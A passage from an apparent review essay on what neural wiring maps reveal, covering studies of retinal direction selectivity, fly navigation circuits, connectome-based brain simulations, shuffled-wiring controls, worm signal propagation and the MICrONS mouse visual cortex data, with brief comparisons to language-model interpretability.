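- The synapses are equally numerous on all sides, but those on one side are stronger.
- Starburst cells also excite the ganglion cell during preferred motion, in a "push-pull" arrangement. This requires plenty of synapses from dendrites that point in the preferred direction.

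Studies with light microscopes had given contradictory answers about the number of contacts.

### Recording the cells, then tracing them

Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011) settled the question in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*. They projected moving bars onto a piece of mouse retina and recorded 634 cells with calcium imaging. Of these, 25 were direction-selective ganglion cells of the type they wanted, with preferred directions that fell into four groups. The researchers then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope and found the recorded cells again. They needed the recordings because the shape of one of these ganglion cells does not reveal its preferred direction.

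The team traced only what the question required. They followed contacts from six ganglion cells back to 24 starburst cells, then inspected all 9,260 places where the two kinds of cell came within 1.5 micrometres of each other. At 831 of these, the contact had the shape of a synapse. The stain did not show the inside of the cells, so the team checked 43 contacts of the same shape in a second, conventionally stained retina. All 43 had the usual details of a synapse.

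Starburst cells on the null side of a ganglion cell, the side from which null motion approaches, made 524 of the synapses, while those on the opposite side made 41. Most of the connected dendrites pointed roughly in the null direction. Dendrites that point this way are most active during null motion, when the GABA they release suppresses the ganglion cell.

The difference in synapse numbers is large enough to explain the asymmetry without stronger synapses, although those could add to it. Very few synapses came from dendrites pointing in the preferred direction, which made the push-pull arrangement unlikely. Briggman and colleagues left open a different version, in which starburst cells act on the bipolar cells.

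The tracing also showed that the synapses depend on the direction of the individual dendrite, as well as on which two cells are involved. Recordings from pairs of cells could not have tested this. Where a starburst cell lay off to one side of a ganglion cell, about 75 percent of its synapses came from dendrites that pointed closer to the null direction than the line between the two cell bodies did.

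The blog post *Connectomics in the retina* (2012) praised the work but called it "a lot of work for a pretty straightforward result". The result looks straightforward mainly in hindsight. The team found 2,650 places where the cells touched without forming a synapse, and some where a thin sheet of another cell separated them. A light microscope could not reliably distinguish either case from a real connection.

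### Slow inputs near the cell body, fast ones farther out

This explained how ganglion cells get their direction preference from starburst dendrites, but not why the dendrites respond best to outward motion. Kim, Greene and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* that slow bipolar cells connect near the starburst cell's body and fast ones farther out.

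Suppose the slow cells respond 130 milliseconds after an edge passes them and the fast cells after 50. The two inputs are 40 micrometres apart, and the edge moves at half a millimetre per second, so it takes 80 milliseconds to cross between them.

| Motion | Slow signal arrives | Fast signal arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | 0 + 130 = 130 ms | 80 + 50 = 130 ms | 0 ms |
| Inward | 80 + 130 = 210 ms | 0 + 50 = 50 ms | 160 ms |

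During outward motion the signals coincide and produce one large response, whereas during inward motion the fast signal ends before the slow one arrives. If the edge moves twice as fast, the signals arrive 40 milliseconds apart during outward motion and 120 milliseconds apart during inward motion, so the dendrite still favours outward motion, but less clearly. In the team's model, the fast input also dips below its resting level after its first response. This dip sharpens the preference by cancelling part of the slow signal during inward motion.

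Kim and colleagues tested their hypothesis on the images from 2011. Paid workers and volunteers playing an online game, EyeWire, corrected a computer's tracing of 195 bipolar cell axons and 79 starburst cells. Type 2 bipolar cells mostly touched the starburst dendrites near the cell body, and type 3a cells touched them farther out. Other researchers had already found that type 2 cells lag type 3a cells by 50 to 100 milliseconds.

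A rival theory put the delay inside the dendrite. Signals that enter near the cell body take longer to reach the tip, so outward motion would again make signals arrive there together. But in its simplest form, this theory implies the cell body should respond best to inward motion, and recordings show the opposite. Kim and colleagues also proposed a direct test. If their own mechanism dominates, light on the far end of a dendrite should produce a faster response at the cell body than light near the cell body.

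Later work has supported the idea only in part. Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues concluded in *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity* (2022) that the timing and position of glutamate input from bipolar cells contribute to the dendrites' preference. However, the review *New insights into retinal circuits through EM connectomics* reports that the near input was identified as type 1 rather than type 2 in a newer set of images. Because the stain hid the synapses, Kim and colleagues had measured how much surface the cells shared, so this kind of mistake was possible. Wu, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity*, still consider both the delay inside the dendrite and the differently timed inputs in their model of the macaque's starburst cell.

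In *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019) used genetic changes and light-controlled stimulation to remove the directional preference from starburst dendrites, yet the ganglion cells remained remarkably selective. They attribute this to a parallel mechanism that depends on the relative timing of excitation and inhibition, which comes from differences in how the acetylcholine and GABA synapses connect to ganglion cells. The asymmetric wiring found in 2011 still matters, but a ganglion cell can detect direction without the mechanism that Kim and colleagues proposed.

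### A compass in the fly's brain

To find its way back to food in the dark, an animal has to keep track of which way it is facing. Mammals have head-direction cells, each active when the head points a particular way. Theorists proposed that these cells form a ring attractor.

A circle of neurons can represent an animal's heading, with each neuron standing for one direction. Each neuron excites its neighbours and, usually through other cells, inhibits those farther away. Activity then settles into a single bump, which can rest anywhere on the circle and persists without input. When the animal turns, a second set of neurons copies the bump and feeds it back one step to the side, which moves it round the circle.

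Some models needed neurons that excite each other, but the model in *Angular Path Integration by Moving "Hill of Activity"* (Song and Wang, 2005) produced a moving bump without such connections. The theories therefore differed about wiring, but this was hard to check in mammals, because their head-direction cells are scattered over large areas and not arranged by heading.

Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, filmed neurons in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the centre of the fly's brain, while the fly walked on a ball in a virtual reality arena. A bump of activity moved round the ring as the fly turned. It followed landmarks when they were visible and the fly's own movements in darkness, and it persisted when the fly stood still in the dark.

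These recordings fitted the theory but did not show how the cells were connected. Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018) point out in *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex* that most models had relied on connections guessed from which cells overlapped under a light microscope. The team tested 70 pairs of cell types by stimulating one type and recording the other, but this technique cannot easily separate direct connections from indirect ones.

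The half-brain map of 2020 made a closer check possible. In *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021) analysed the roughly 3,000 neurons of the central complex, the navigation centre that includes the ellipsoid body. The compass neurons belong to a network of loops that resembles a ring attractor. They connect to a group of interneurons whose pattern of synapses should keep the bump in the shape of a sine wave. Theorists had used sine waves in their models largely for convenience. Larry Abbott, a theorist at Columbia University, calls the match between the models and the wiring "the theorist's dream come true" in the Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome*.

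The wiring map could have contradicted the ring attractor theory, so the match is evidence for the theory. But the map leaves out gap junctions and neuropeptides, and the match does not establish which version of the ring attractor a fly uses.

### Adding arrows with sine waves

A fly does not always move in the direction it faces, because wind can push it sideways and it can walk backwards. To remember where it has been, it needs its direction of travel relative to the outside world. This is the sum of its heading and its direction of movement relative to its body. Two teams described the circuit that computes this sum in papers published together: Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022), in *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, and Lu, Behbahani and colleagues (2022), in *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*.

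Both teams studied hΔB cells, here called travel cells, which have their own bump of activity in another part of the central complex, the fan-shaped body. Lyu and colleagues showed tethered flies moving dots that simulated flight in six directions. The gap between the heading bump and the travel bump matched the simulated direction of travel relative to the fly's body.

The travel cells receive input from four groups of neurons, two on each side of the brain. Each group carries a copy of the heading bump, and the height of the copy depends on how fast the fly is moving along one diagonal: forward-left, forward-right, backward-left or backward-right. A bump shaped like a sine wave can represent an arrow. Its height gives the arrow's length, and the position of its peak gives the angle. Adding two such waves produces a wave that represents the sum of their arrows.

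Suppose a fly faces 0° and moves at a speed of 4 along the forward-right diagonal (+45°) and 3 along the forward-left (−45°). The backward groups are silent. At position x across the fan-shaped body, the travel cells receive

4 cos(x − 45°) + 3 cos(x + 45°) = 5 cos(x − 8°)

| Position x | −90° | −45° | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-right wave | −2.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Forward-left wave | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0 | −2.1 |
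| Sum | −0.7 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

Negative numbers stand for activity below the average. The sum peaks at about 8°, and its height is 5 because two arrows of lengths 3 and 4 at right angles add up to one of length 5. If the fly turns 90° to the right and moves the same way relative to its body, both waves shift by 90° and the peak moves to 98°.

*Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* explains that these neurons can signal only by becoming more active, so the circuit needs separate groups of them for backward movement. Two arrows would be enough if they could point backwards as well as forwards.

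The angles come from the wiring. Axons from the left and right sides reach the fan-shaped body shifted about an eighth of its width from the heading signal, in opposite directions. The whole width stands for 360°, so an eighth is 45°. The backward groups connect to the travel cells' dendrites, which lie half a width from those cells' axons. This adds 180°, turning 45° into 225°, or −135°.

### Testing the circuit

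Lyu and colleagues added up the four waves at their measured heights and correctly predicted the position of the travel bump without tuning any parameters to fit the result. The prediction worked about as well when they replaced the ideal angles and equal weights with values from the half-brain map. Lu and colleagues built a model using the numbers of cells and synapses in the map. When they removed the shift between left and right from the wiring, the model no longer tracked travel direction properly.

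They also tested it by making a dark object loom in front of living flies. When a fly walked backwards, its travel bump typically jumped about halfway across the fan-shaped body, while its heading bump did not move.

An earlier theory proposed instead that the input neurons accumulate the distance travelled along two diagonals, with no separate signal for travel direction. Lu and colleagues found four diagonals, no evidence of accumulation, and wiring that combines all four inputs in the travel cells.

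The map did not settle where the forward groups mainly act on the travel cells. Lyu and colleagues assumed that they act mainly through synapses on the axons. Lu and colleagues counted synapses on axons and dendrites equally, and their model got worse when they weighted them differently. Choosing between these assumptions would require knowing the synaptic strengths, which the map does not include.

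Disturbing the neurons gave more direct evidence. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the compass neurons' output, the travel signal lost its link to the visual landmark. Exciting the backward groups, or suppressing the forward ones, moved the signal to roughly the opposite side from the heading bump, as the model predicted. The experiments were limited because the team measured the signal in a cell type that receives input from the travel cells, and because most of the experiments had to exclude about 70 percent of the flies for flying poorly.

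Lu and colleagues connected the circuit to behaviour. They put flies in a dark, ring-shaped channel and activated a fly's sugar-sensing neurons whenever it entered one zone. After the stimulation stopped, normal flies often came back and searched around the zone. Flies with disturbed forward groups also searched, but often in the wrong place.

### What the two cases share

Wiring was so informative in these cases because researchers could combine it with four other things:

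1. **A defined task.** They could say what the circuit had to compute, and measure it, before they examined the wiring.
2. **Rival theories.** At least two explanations predicted different connections, so the map could count against one of them.
3. **Matching recordings.** They knew how the traced cells, or cells of the same type, behaved in living tissue.
4. **A perturbation.** They could disturb the cells and see whether the predicted change followed.

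The 2011 retina study matched recordings to wiring most closely, because it recorded and mapped the same individual cells. Kim and colleagues took their timings from retinas other than the one they mapped. The fly teams recorded from different flies than the one in the map, relying on cell types that recur across flies.

Perturbation is the step researchers most need to include. Wiring and timing data both supported the mechanism that Kim and colleagues proposed, but neither showed that ganglion cells could function without it.

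### The map that was already there

Supporters of a map-first strategy can point out that neither fly team made its own map. Both used the half-brain map, which took an estimated 50 person-years to proofread and has more than 1,700 registered users, according to the Simons Foundation article. Nobody would have paid for that work to study travel direction alone. Kim and colleagues also answered their question with images that another team had collected for a different purpose.

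Hulse and colleagues' work is even better evidence for this view. Starting from the wiring, they proposed that the fly could calculate its travel direction by adding sine waves, while Lyu and colleagues were reaching the same idea through recordings. Researchers therefore used the map to form a hypothesis as well as to test one. But Hulse and colleagues could interpret the wiring this way partly because earlier recordings had shown that compass neurons track heading.

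A complete map is not always necessary. In the retina, Briggman and colleagues needed to trace only about 30 cells because they knew which cells to start from. A general map is more valuable when the relevant cells are spread across several structures or nobody has identified them yet, as with the fly's travel cells. Together, the cases are a reason to map animals that many laboratories already record and manipulate, but little reason to map tissue about which nobody has a precise question.

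### The same ingredients in language models

The rhyming-couplet experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had all four ingredients, although it used a description of activations instead of a wiring map. The task was to finish the couplet. A model could plan its rhyme in advance or find one only at the end of the line, and only planning would leave the word in its activations beforehand. The activations served as the recording, and replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" was the perturbation.

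Google DeepMind's early work on improving SAEs in 2024 lacked most of these features. The researchers were not trying to explain a particular behaviour, and failing to improve the reconstruction score would not have disproved any theory of how the model worked. Their later comparison of SAEs with ordinary probes was more informative because the SAEs could perform worse than the probes.

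## Does the wiring predict the activity? The fruit fly

The retina and navigation studies combined wiring with recordings from living cells. A stricter test of a connectome is to predict activity from the wiring, with as little other information as possible, then check the prediction in an animal. The fruit fly suits this test because its map covers the whole brain and researchers can switch on single cell types in living flies.

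The wiring map leaves out synaptic strengths, whether some synapses excite or inhibit, how fast each neuron responds, gap junctions and neuromodulators. A modeller has to supply these to run a simulation.

### One diagram, two behaviours

Suppose neurons A and B inhibit each other through ten synapses in each direction, and each receives a steady outside input of 10. Their firing rates settle where

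A = max(0, 10 − wB)

B = max(0, 10 − wA)

Here w is the combined strength of the ten synapses, and the maximum is there because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate.

| Strength of one synapse | w | Rate of A | Rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 10 or 0 | 0 or 10 |

With weak synapses (w < 1), the two neurons return to equal firing rates after any disturbance. With strong synapses (w > 1), whichever neuron starts slightly ahead silences the other and stays on, so the pair can store a choice. The wiring map would look the same in both cases.

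A recording from A alone would be enough to determine B's firing rate. If A fires at 6.7, w must be 0.5 and B must also fire at 6.7. If A is silent, B must be firing at 10. Someone with the recording but not the wiring could conclude nothing about B.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied the same problem in larger networks. They simulated a "teacher" network to stand in for a brain, and gave a "student" network the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons. They then trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons. The student predicted the activity of the remaining neurons well above chance, while students without the wiring failed. The number of recordings the student needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of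 the network.

That is encouraging for anyone working on a large brain, since a few well-chosen recordings might improve predictions a lot. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, but all of them were simulations, so no neuromodulator or unmapped gap junction could make the student's predictions wrong.

### A whole brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tried the simplest approach, which was to give every neuron in the fly brain the same properties. Each of their 127,400 neurons is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Its voltage rises with excitatory input and leaks back towards a resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. For neuron i,

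dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

where vᵢ is the voltage, gᵢ is the synaptic input still acting on the neuron, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When neuron j fires, gᵢ changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

sign × number of synapses from j to i × 0.275 mV

The sign comes from the neurotransmitter that software predicts for neuron j. The resting level is −52 mV and the threshold is −45 mV. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a spike at the same moment, or if weaker inputs arrive in quick succession.

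The 0.275 mV is the model's only free parameter. The team took everything else from earlier recordings and models, and did no training.

The team tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire. That result is weak evidence, because the team had chosen the free parameter to produce it. The other predictions are more informative. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the extension. In the model, all ten responded, and eight could activate MN9.

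The team also activated 106 cell types with light, one type at a time, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 of them would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. It predicted no effect for the other 95 and was wrong about 4. Overall, it was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 87 percent, so the ten correct positive predictions are more impressive than the overall accuracy.

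Another prediction went against the existing view, which linked taste neurons with a receptor called Ir94e to attraction to low salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9. Activating them in flies reduced the response to weak sugar but did not block the response to strong sugar, both as the model predicted.

In the grooming circuit, simulation showed a difference in activity that is not obvious from the list of connections. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna connect directly to the same interneuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the interneuron, and calcium imaging confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, but the team has not tested that explanation in flies.

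Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions in total, and 91 percent agreed with experiments. Excluding the screen of 106 cell types, most of which had no effect, the figure is 84 percent. Some of the failures have plausible causes. The model missed the effect of an inhibitory cell type called Phantom, probably because every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. It also missed the effect of Usnea, a cell type that seems to work through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

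### The same numbers in a brain and nerve cord

In October 2026 another team applied the same parameters to a different fly. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from a female's brain and nerve cord and tested 15 pathways with known roles against criteria written down beforehand. Seven passed. A pathway usually worked if it supplied at least about 2 percent of its target's input synapses.

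Several of the model's failures came from things missing from the map. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, failed to activate the jump motor neuron in the model. The map contains only 13 synapses between them, but in a real fly gap junctions also join the two cells. When the team added a connection to stand in for the gap junctions, the pathway worked. Another neuron turns a walking fly partly by reducing the activity of the legs on one side. The model had no baseline leg activity to reduce, and the effect began to appear only when the team added background activity.

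The model also handled smell badly. Each odour activated 68 percent of its Kenyon cells, the neurons that a fly uses to learn about smells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly. The team could bring this close to the normal range by reducing one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original strength. So even where the wiring is right, treating all synapses as equally strong can produce activity unlike the animal's.

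Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources, compared with 18 percent for a rewired network in which each neuron kept its numbers of connections and their signs. A hand-written rule calculated the turns from the difference in odour between left and right, while the network supplied the drive to the legs and a number for how attractive the odour was. In a smaller arena with three sources, the rewired fly reached an average of 0.10 sources, but 2.55 when the team fixed the attraction number at roughly its normal value. The experiment is good evidence that the real wiring carries an attraction signal from the nose, but not that it computes the route.

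### Training the unknown values

Instead of using the same values for every neuron, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, let a computer find the missing ones. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The strength of each connection was

sign × number of synapses × α

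with a separate α for each pair of connected cell types. Each cell type also had its own time constant and resting voltage. That left 734 unknown values, whereas a model without the wiring would have had more than a million.

The team trained these values by showing the network video and rewarding accurate estimates of how each part of the image was moving. The training used no recordings from flies, so the team could use such recordings to check the result. They trained 50 networks from different starting points and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

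Some visual neurons respond mainly when light increases and others when it decreases. Experiments had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the typical prediction across the ten networks was right for all 32. The networks also developed direction-selective responses in T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors, but not in the neurons that provide their input. The networks got some details wrong, such as the response of one T5 input to brief flashes.

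The team then removed parts of the information to see which ones mattered:

| Information in the model | Preference for light or dark | Detection of motion |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained values | Accurate | Accurate, including the preferred direction |
| Full wiring, random values | Accurate | Poor |
| Connections and signs, but no synapse counts | Accurate | Selective for direction, but often the wrong one |
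| Only which cell types connect | Poor | Poor |

The signs of the connections therefore carry much of the information about light and dark, but predicting motion responses requires both detailed wiring and a task to train on. Knowing the task is a large advantage. Researchers already knew that this circuit detects motion, but they have no equally precise task for most of the brain.

The wiring and the task together did not fully determine the activity of the trained networks. One subtype of T4 responds to upward motion in real flies. In the 50 trained networks, it responded to upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The average error was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, puts the error of a network that detects no motion at 5.77, so both groups had learned the task almost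 equally well.

The two groups differed in two of T4's inputs, which had swapped their preferences for light and dark. A researcher who measured T4's preferred direction could discard the networks that had it wrong, and the remaining networks would also have the right preferences for those inputs. As in the smaller two-neuron example, one recording rules out a family of solutions.

### The worm's signals depart from its wiring

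The roundworm allows a broader check, because researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986 and can record most of the neurons in its head at once. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single neurons, one every 30 seconds, while filming the calcium activity of the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 6 percent of the pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

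They compared these measurements with a simulation based on the wiring. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the simulation predicted the size of each response less accurately than guessing the average every time. Many pairs with a direct connection showed no response, and some pairs responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response.

Wrong guesses about the connections' strengths and signs could have caused this mismatch, so the team fitted both to the measurements while allowing only the connections on the map. The fit improved but was still poor. The measurements agreed somewhat better with the wiring in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators normally. Some of the missing signals therefore travel outside the synapses, so no choice of synaptic strengths could reproduce them.

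The worms were immobilised, and the engineered strain was less active than normal, so the atlas describes one state of the nervous system. The atlas still predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

The fly results look much better partly because the tests were easier. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether activating one cell type would produce any response in a few known targets, while Randi and colleagues asked how large the response would be in every neuron they could see. A wiring map seems to be a good guide to strong pathways from the senses to the muscles, but a much poorer guide to the strength of signals across a whole nervous system.

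A similar experiment in the fly would show how much of this difference comes from the animal. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) calls for experiments that disturb neurons to find out how well signals spread across the whole brain. Models have begun to approach whole-brain recordings at the level of brain regions. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) reports that researchers applied a training method called BrainTrace to a spiking network with FlyWire's wiring to model the activity of brain regions at rest. Agreement between regions is a weaker test than agreement between neurons, because many patterns of firing can produce the same regional average.

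### Flies that play video games

In September 2026, soon after the final male map came out, programmers connected it to video games, including Doom and Super Mario 64 (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*). Most of the skill in these demonstrations probably comes from training, although they suggest that a fly's wiring can do far more than predicted.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at the code where it was available. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had learned only one track and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the wiring or changed the connections themselves. For example, *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network* describes training the strength of every connection, after which the network could do sums such as 38 + 45.

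*FlyJack*, a blackjack demonstration, does not change the fly's synapses. It converts the cards into smells, simulates the brain's response and uses a trained readout to choose a move. Good play would not show that the fly's wiring is suited to cards, because even a random network can mix its inputs in enough ways for a trained readout to find a useful combination.

The clearest warning is a "digital sphinx", a simulated fly body controlled by a network based on a worm's wiring. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that it appeared two weeks after the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Minnick and colleagues explain that a trained decoder connects the worm network to the body, and that the body walked like a fly. If a worm's wiring can do this, lifelike walking is no evidence that the wiring came from a fly.

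### Does shuffled wiring do as well?

The right control is to shuffle the wiring, train the shuffled network the same way and compare the results. Shiu and colleagues ran a simpler version without training. Sugar activated MN9 in all 100 simulations with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled connection strengths. However, the team had chosen its free parameter to make the real wiring work and used the same value for the shuffled networks, which weakens the control. The rewired network that Minnick and colleagues tested also used this value.

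Liu measured how much settings trained for the real wiring can distort comparisons with altered wiring. One test used the trained visual networks from Lappalainen and colleagues and kept their settings fixed. Scrambling the spatial pattern of the connections damages the network, but it raised the error by only 7 percent. Rotating the pattern by 180 degrees raised the error by 32 percent, even though the rotated network can detect motion almost as well as the original when its parameters and readout suit it.

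A fairer comparison tunes each network separately and allows only values that agree with measurements from real flies. Liu did this with a model of smell learning, comparing the real wiring with versions that shuffled the outputs of the Kenyon cells. With separate tuning alone, the real wiring was more accurate by 0.09, but it was less accurate by 0.09 when Liu also required a realistic mix of active Kenyon cells. At the mix that imaging studies imply, the real wiring learned the task in only 1 of 120 settings, while the shuffled versions learned it in about a third. Because flies can learn smells, Liu concludes that the model is inadequate, not that the fly's wiring is bad.

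The result for the compass circuit was firmer. In Liu's model, the real wiring held a stable bump of activity in 42 percent of 400 settings, while networks with all their connections rewired never did. A pilot experiment in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) seems to contradict this, because thoroughly shuffled networks retained a heading over 40 time steps as well as the real wiring did.

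The likely reason is that Liu varied only six values for the whole circuit, whereas the pilot trained the gain of each neuron or cell type, which gave the shuffled networks more ways to compensate. Task scores in the pilot did not distinguish the real wiring from the shuffled wiring, but all four successful networks with real wiring formed a ring of activity and none of the 12 shuffled networks did.

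This matters for judging the game-playing flies, because a programmer who trains thousands of connections could probably get shuffled wiring to play as well. Showing that the fly's wiring plays better would require training both equally. Liu describes a preprint by Dhiman in which the fly's visual wiring seemed to learn faster than a random network. The advantage disappeared when both started from the same random values and each neuron had as many connections in the random network as in the fly, although the test covered only the first few steps of training.

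### Language models have no missing parameters

The fly modellers had to guess some parameters, but anyone with a language model's weights has all of that model's parameters. Missing parameters therefore can't be the reason if they still can't explain the language model's behaviour.

The fly models can help researchers decide where to look. Shiu and colleagues could interpret their simulation because sugar activated at most 455 of its 127,400 neurons at the rates they tested, those neurons belonged to types they could find in living flies, and they knew what MN9 does. A researcher studying deception in a language model may have no agreed list of parts and no single output that counts as deception. An attribution graph can narrow the search on a single prompt, but the researcher still has to decide what the graph's parts mean.

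Training can also produce different mechanisms for the same behaviour, as it did for the T4 neurons. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 small networks on four tasks and found that networks with similar performance could work in very different ways. An explanation of one language model may therefore fail for its successor, even if the two behave alike.

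The networks with random weights that Méloux and colleagues discuss serve as a control, like shuffled wiring. A probe trained to detect lies may do much of the computation itself, as the readout did in the blackjack demonstration. If the probe does equally well on a copy of the model with random weights, its success isn't evidence that the original model learned to represent lying.

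## Does wiring combined with activity reveal new principles? The MICrONS project

Fly researchers can record activity in one animal and look up the wiring in another, but this doesn't work in the mammalian cortex, where a single cell type contains a huge number of neurons that generally respond to different things. Bae and colleagues conclude that researchers need the activity and the wiring of the same cortical neurons, and the MICrONS project collected both from one mouse. In 1979 Francis Crick had used almost exactly this experiment as an example of "asking for the impossible".

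### What the sponsor wanted

IARPA funded the map in the hope of improving artificial intelligence. According to IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, the programme "seeks to revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". The target abilities included learning from a single example, grouping data without labels and picking out the objects in a scene. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* reported in 2016 that three teams would share the funding over five years.

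Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme, argued that turning a theory of perception into working code requires millions of choices, mostly made by guesswork, and that measurements from the brain would narrow them down. David Mumford, a mathematician outside the project, welcomed the data but thought that applying the lessons to artificial networks was "a little more far out". Jeff Lichtman, whose laboratory belonged to one of the teams, saw no risk of being wrong because he had no hypothesis to test ("There's no idea"). He wanted to look at the cortex because nobody had seen it in such detail.

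The teams originally planned to record rodents during perception and learning tasks, but the mouse in the main dataset only watched videos. The recordings are therefore a poor source of evidence about the brain's learning rules, which IARPA had hoped to copy.

### What the data can answer

The mapped cubic millimetre covers parts of three higher visual areas and of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. An earlier study of V1 mapped about 1,000 synapses by hand and linked 29 neurons with known responses. MICrONS recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons and detected 524 million synapses.

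Unfinished axons are the main limit, because fewer than 2 percent of the neurons had proofread axons when the dataset was published. Bae and colleagues describe a fully proofread V1 neuron with 1,412 output synapses. Of these, 1,053 lead to an identifiable cell, and 365 to a cell whose recorded activity researchers have matched to the wiring. Outside users face the same limit. *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits* (2026) began with 15,434 neurons that had both wiring and activity data, then restricted its analysis to the proofread ones.

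The map can therefore show which cells a proofread neuron connects to and which it passes without connecting. It is much less useful for following signals through a chain of several neurons.

### Neurons that respond alike

Small studies had already found that V1 neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, a pattern called like-to-like wiring. This fits an old proposal by the psychologist Donald Hebb, usually summarised as "neurons that fire together, wire together". But similar neurons might connect more often simply because their branches reach the same places.

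Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, separated these explanations. They used 148 neurons with proofread axons and 4,811 of their partners. A digital twin predicted each neuron's response to 250 new video clips, and the team measured how closely the responses of each pair rose and fell together. For each of the 148 neurons, they compared three groups:

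1. neurons that received a synapse from it;
2. neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon but received no synapse;
3. neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came that close.

The second group is the important control. Within V1, an axon made only about one synapse for every millimetre of dendrite within reach, so it passed many more cells than it connected to.

Connected neurons had the most similar responses, followed by neurons that an axon ran near without connecting to, and then the rest. This held within V1, within the higher visual areas, and for connections in both directions between them. Axons therefore tend to run near neurons with similar responses and to form synapses with the most similar of these.

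The twin also describes what a neuron responds to separately from where in the visual field it responds. Axons ran more often near neurons that matched their own cell in either respect. Among the neurons within reach, however, a synapse was more likely if the two cells responded to similar things, but not if they responded to similar locations.

To test whether this rule for pairs also explained larger groups, the team built a model network that followed only the pair rule and compared it with the mouse. In three of the four kinds of connection they tested, neurons that received input from the same cell resembled one another more than the model predicted.

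These effects are real but small. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.032 between two neurons' response similarity and the size of their synapse, which would explain 0.1 percent of the variation in size. Their p-value, for 6,608 pairs, would fit a correlation closer to 0.12, which would explain just over 1 percent. On either figure, response similarity is a poor predictor of the size of a particular synapse.

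Previous studies had found that connected neurons in the upper layers of V1 prefer edges at similar angles. The MICrONS team saw the same pattern, but the preferred angles of unconnected neurons were just as similar, probably because this patch of V1 has a local bias towards certain angles. Without this control, the team could have reported a successful replication.

All the wiring comes from one mouse, and the statistics treat pairs of neurons as independent samples. Even among the 84 axons that people fully proofread, nobody could trace the typical axon further at 43 percent of its ends. Some neurons in the control groups are therefore probably connected after all, which would make the true effect larger than measured.

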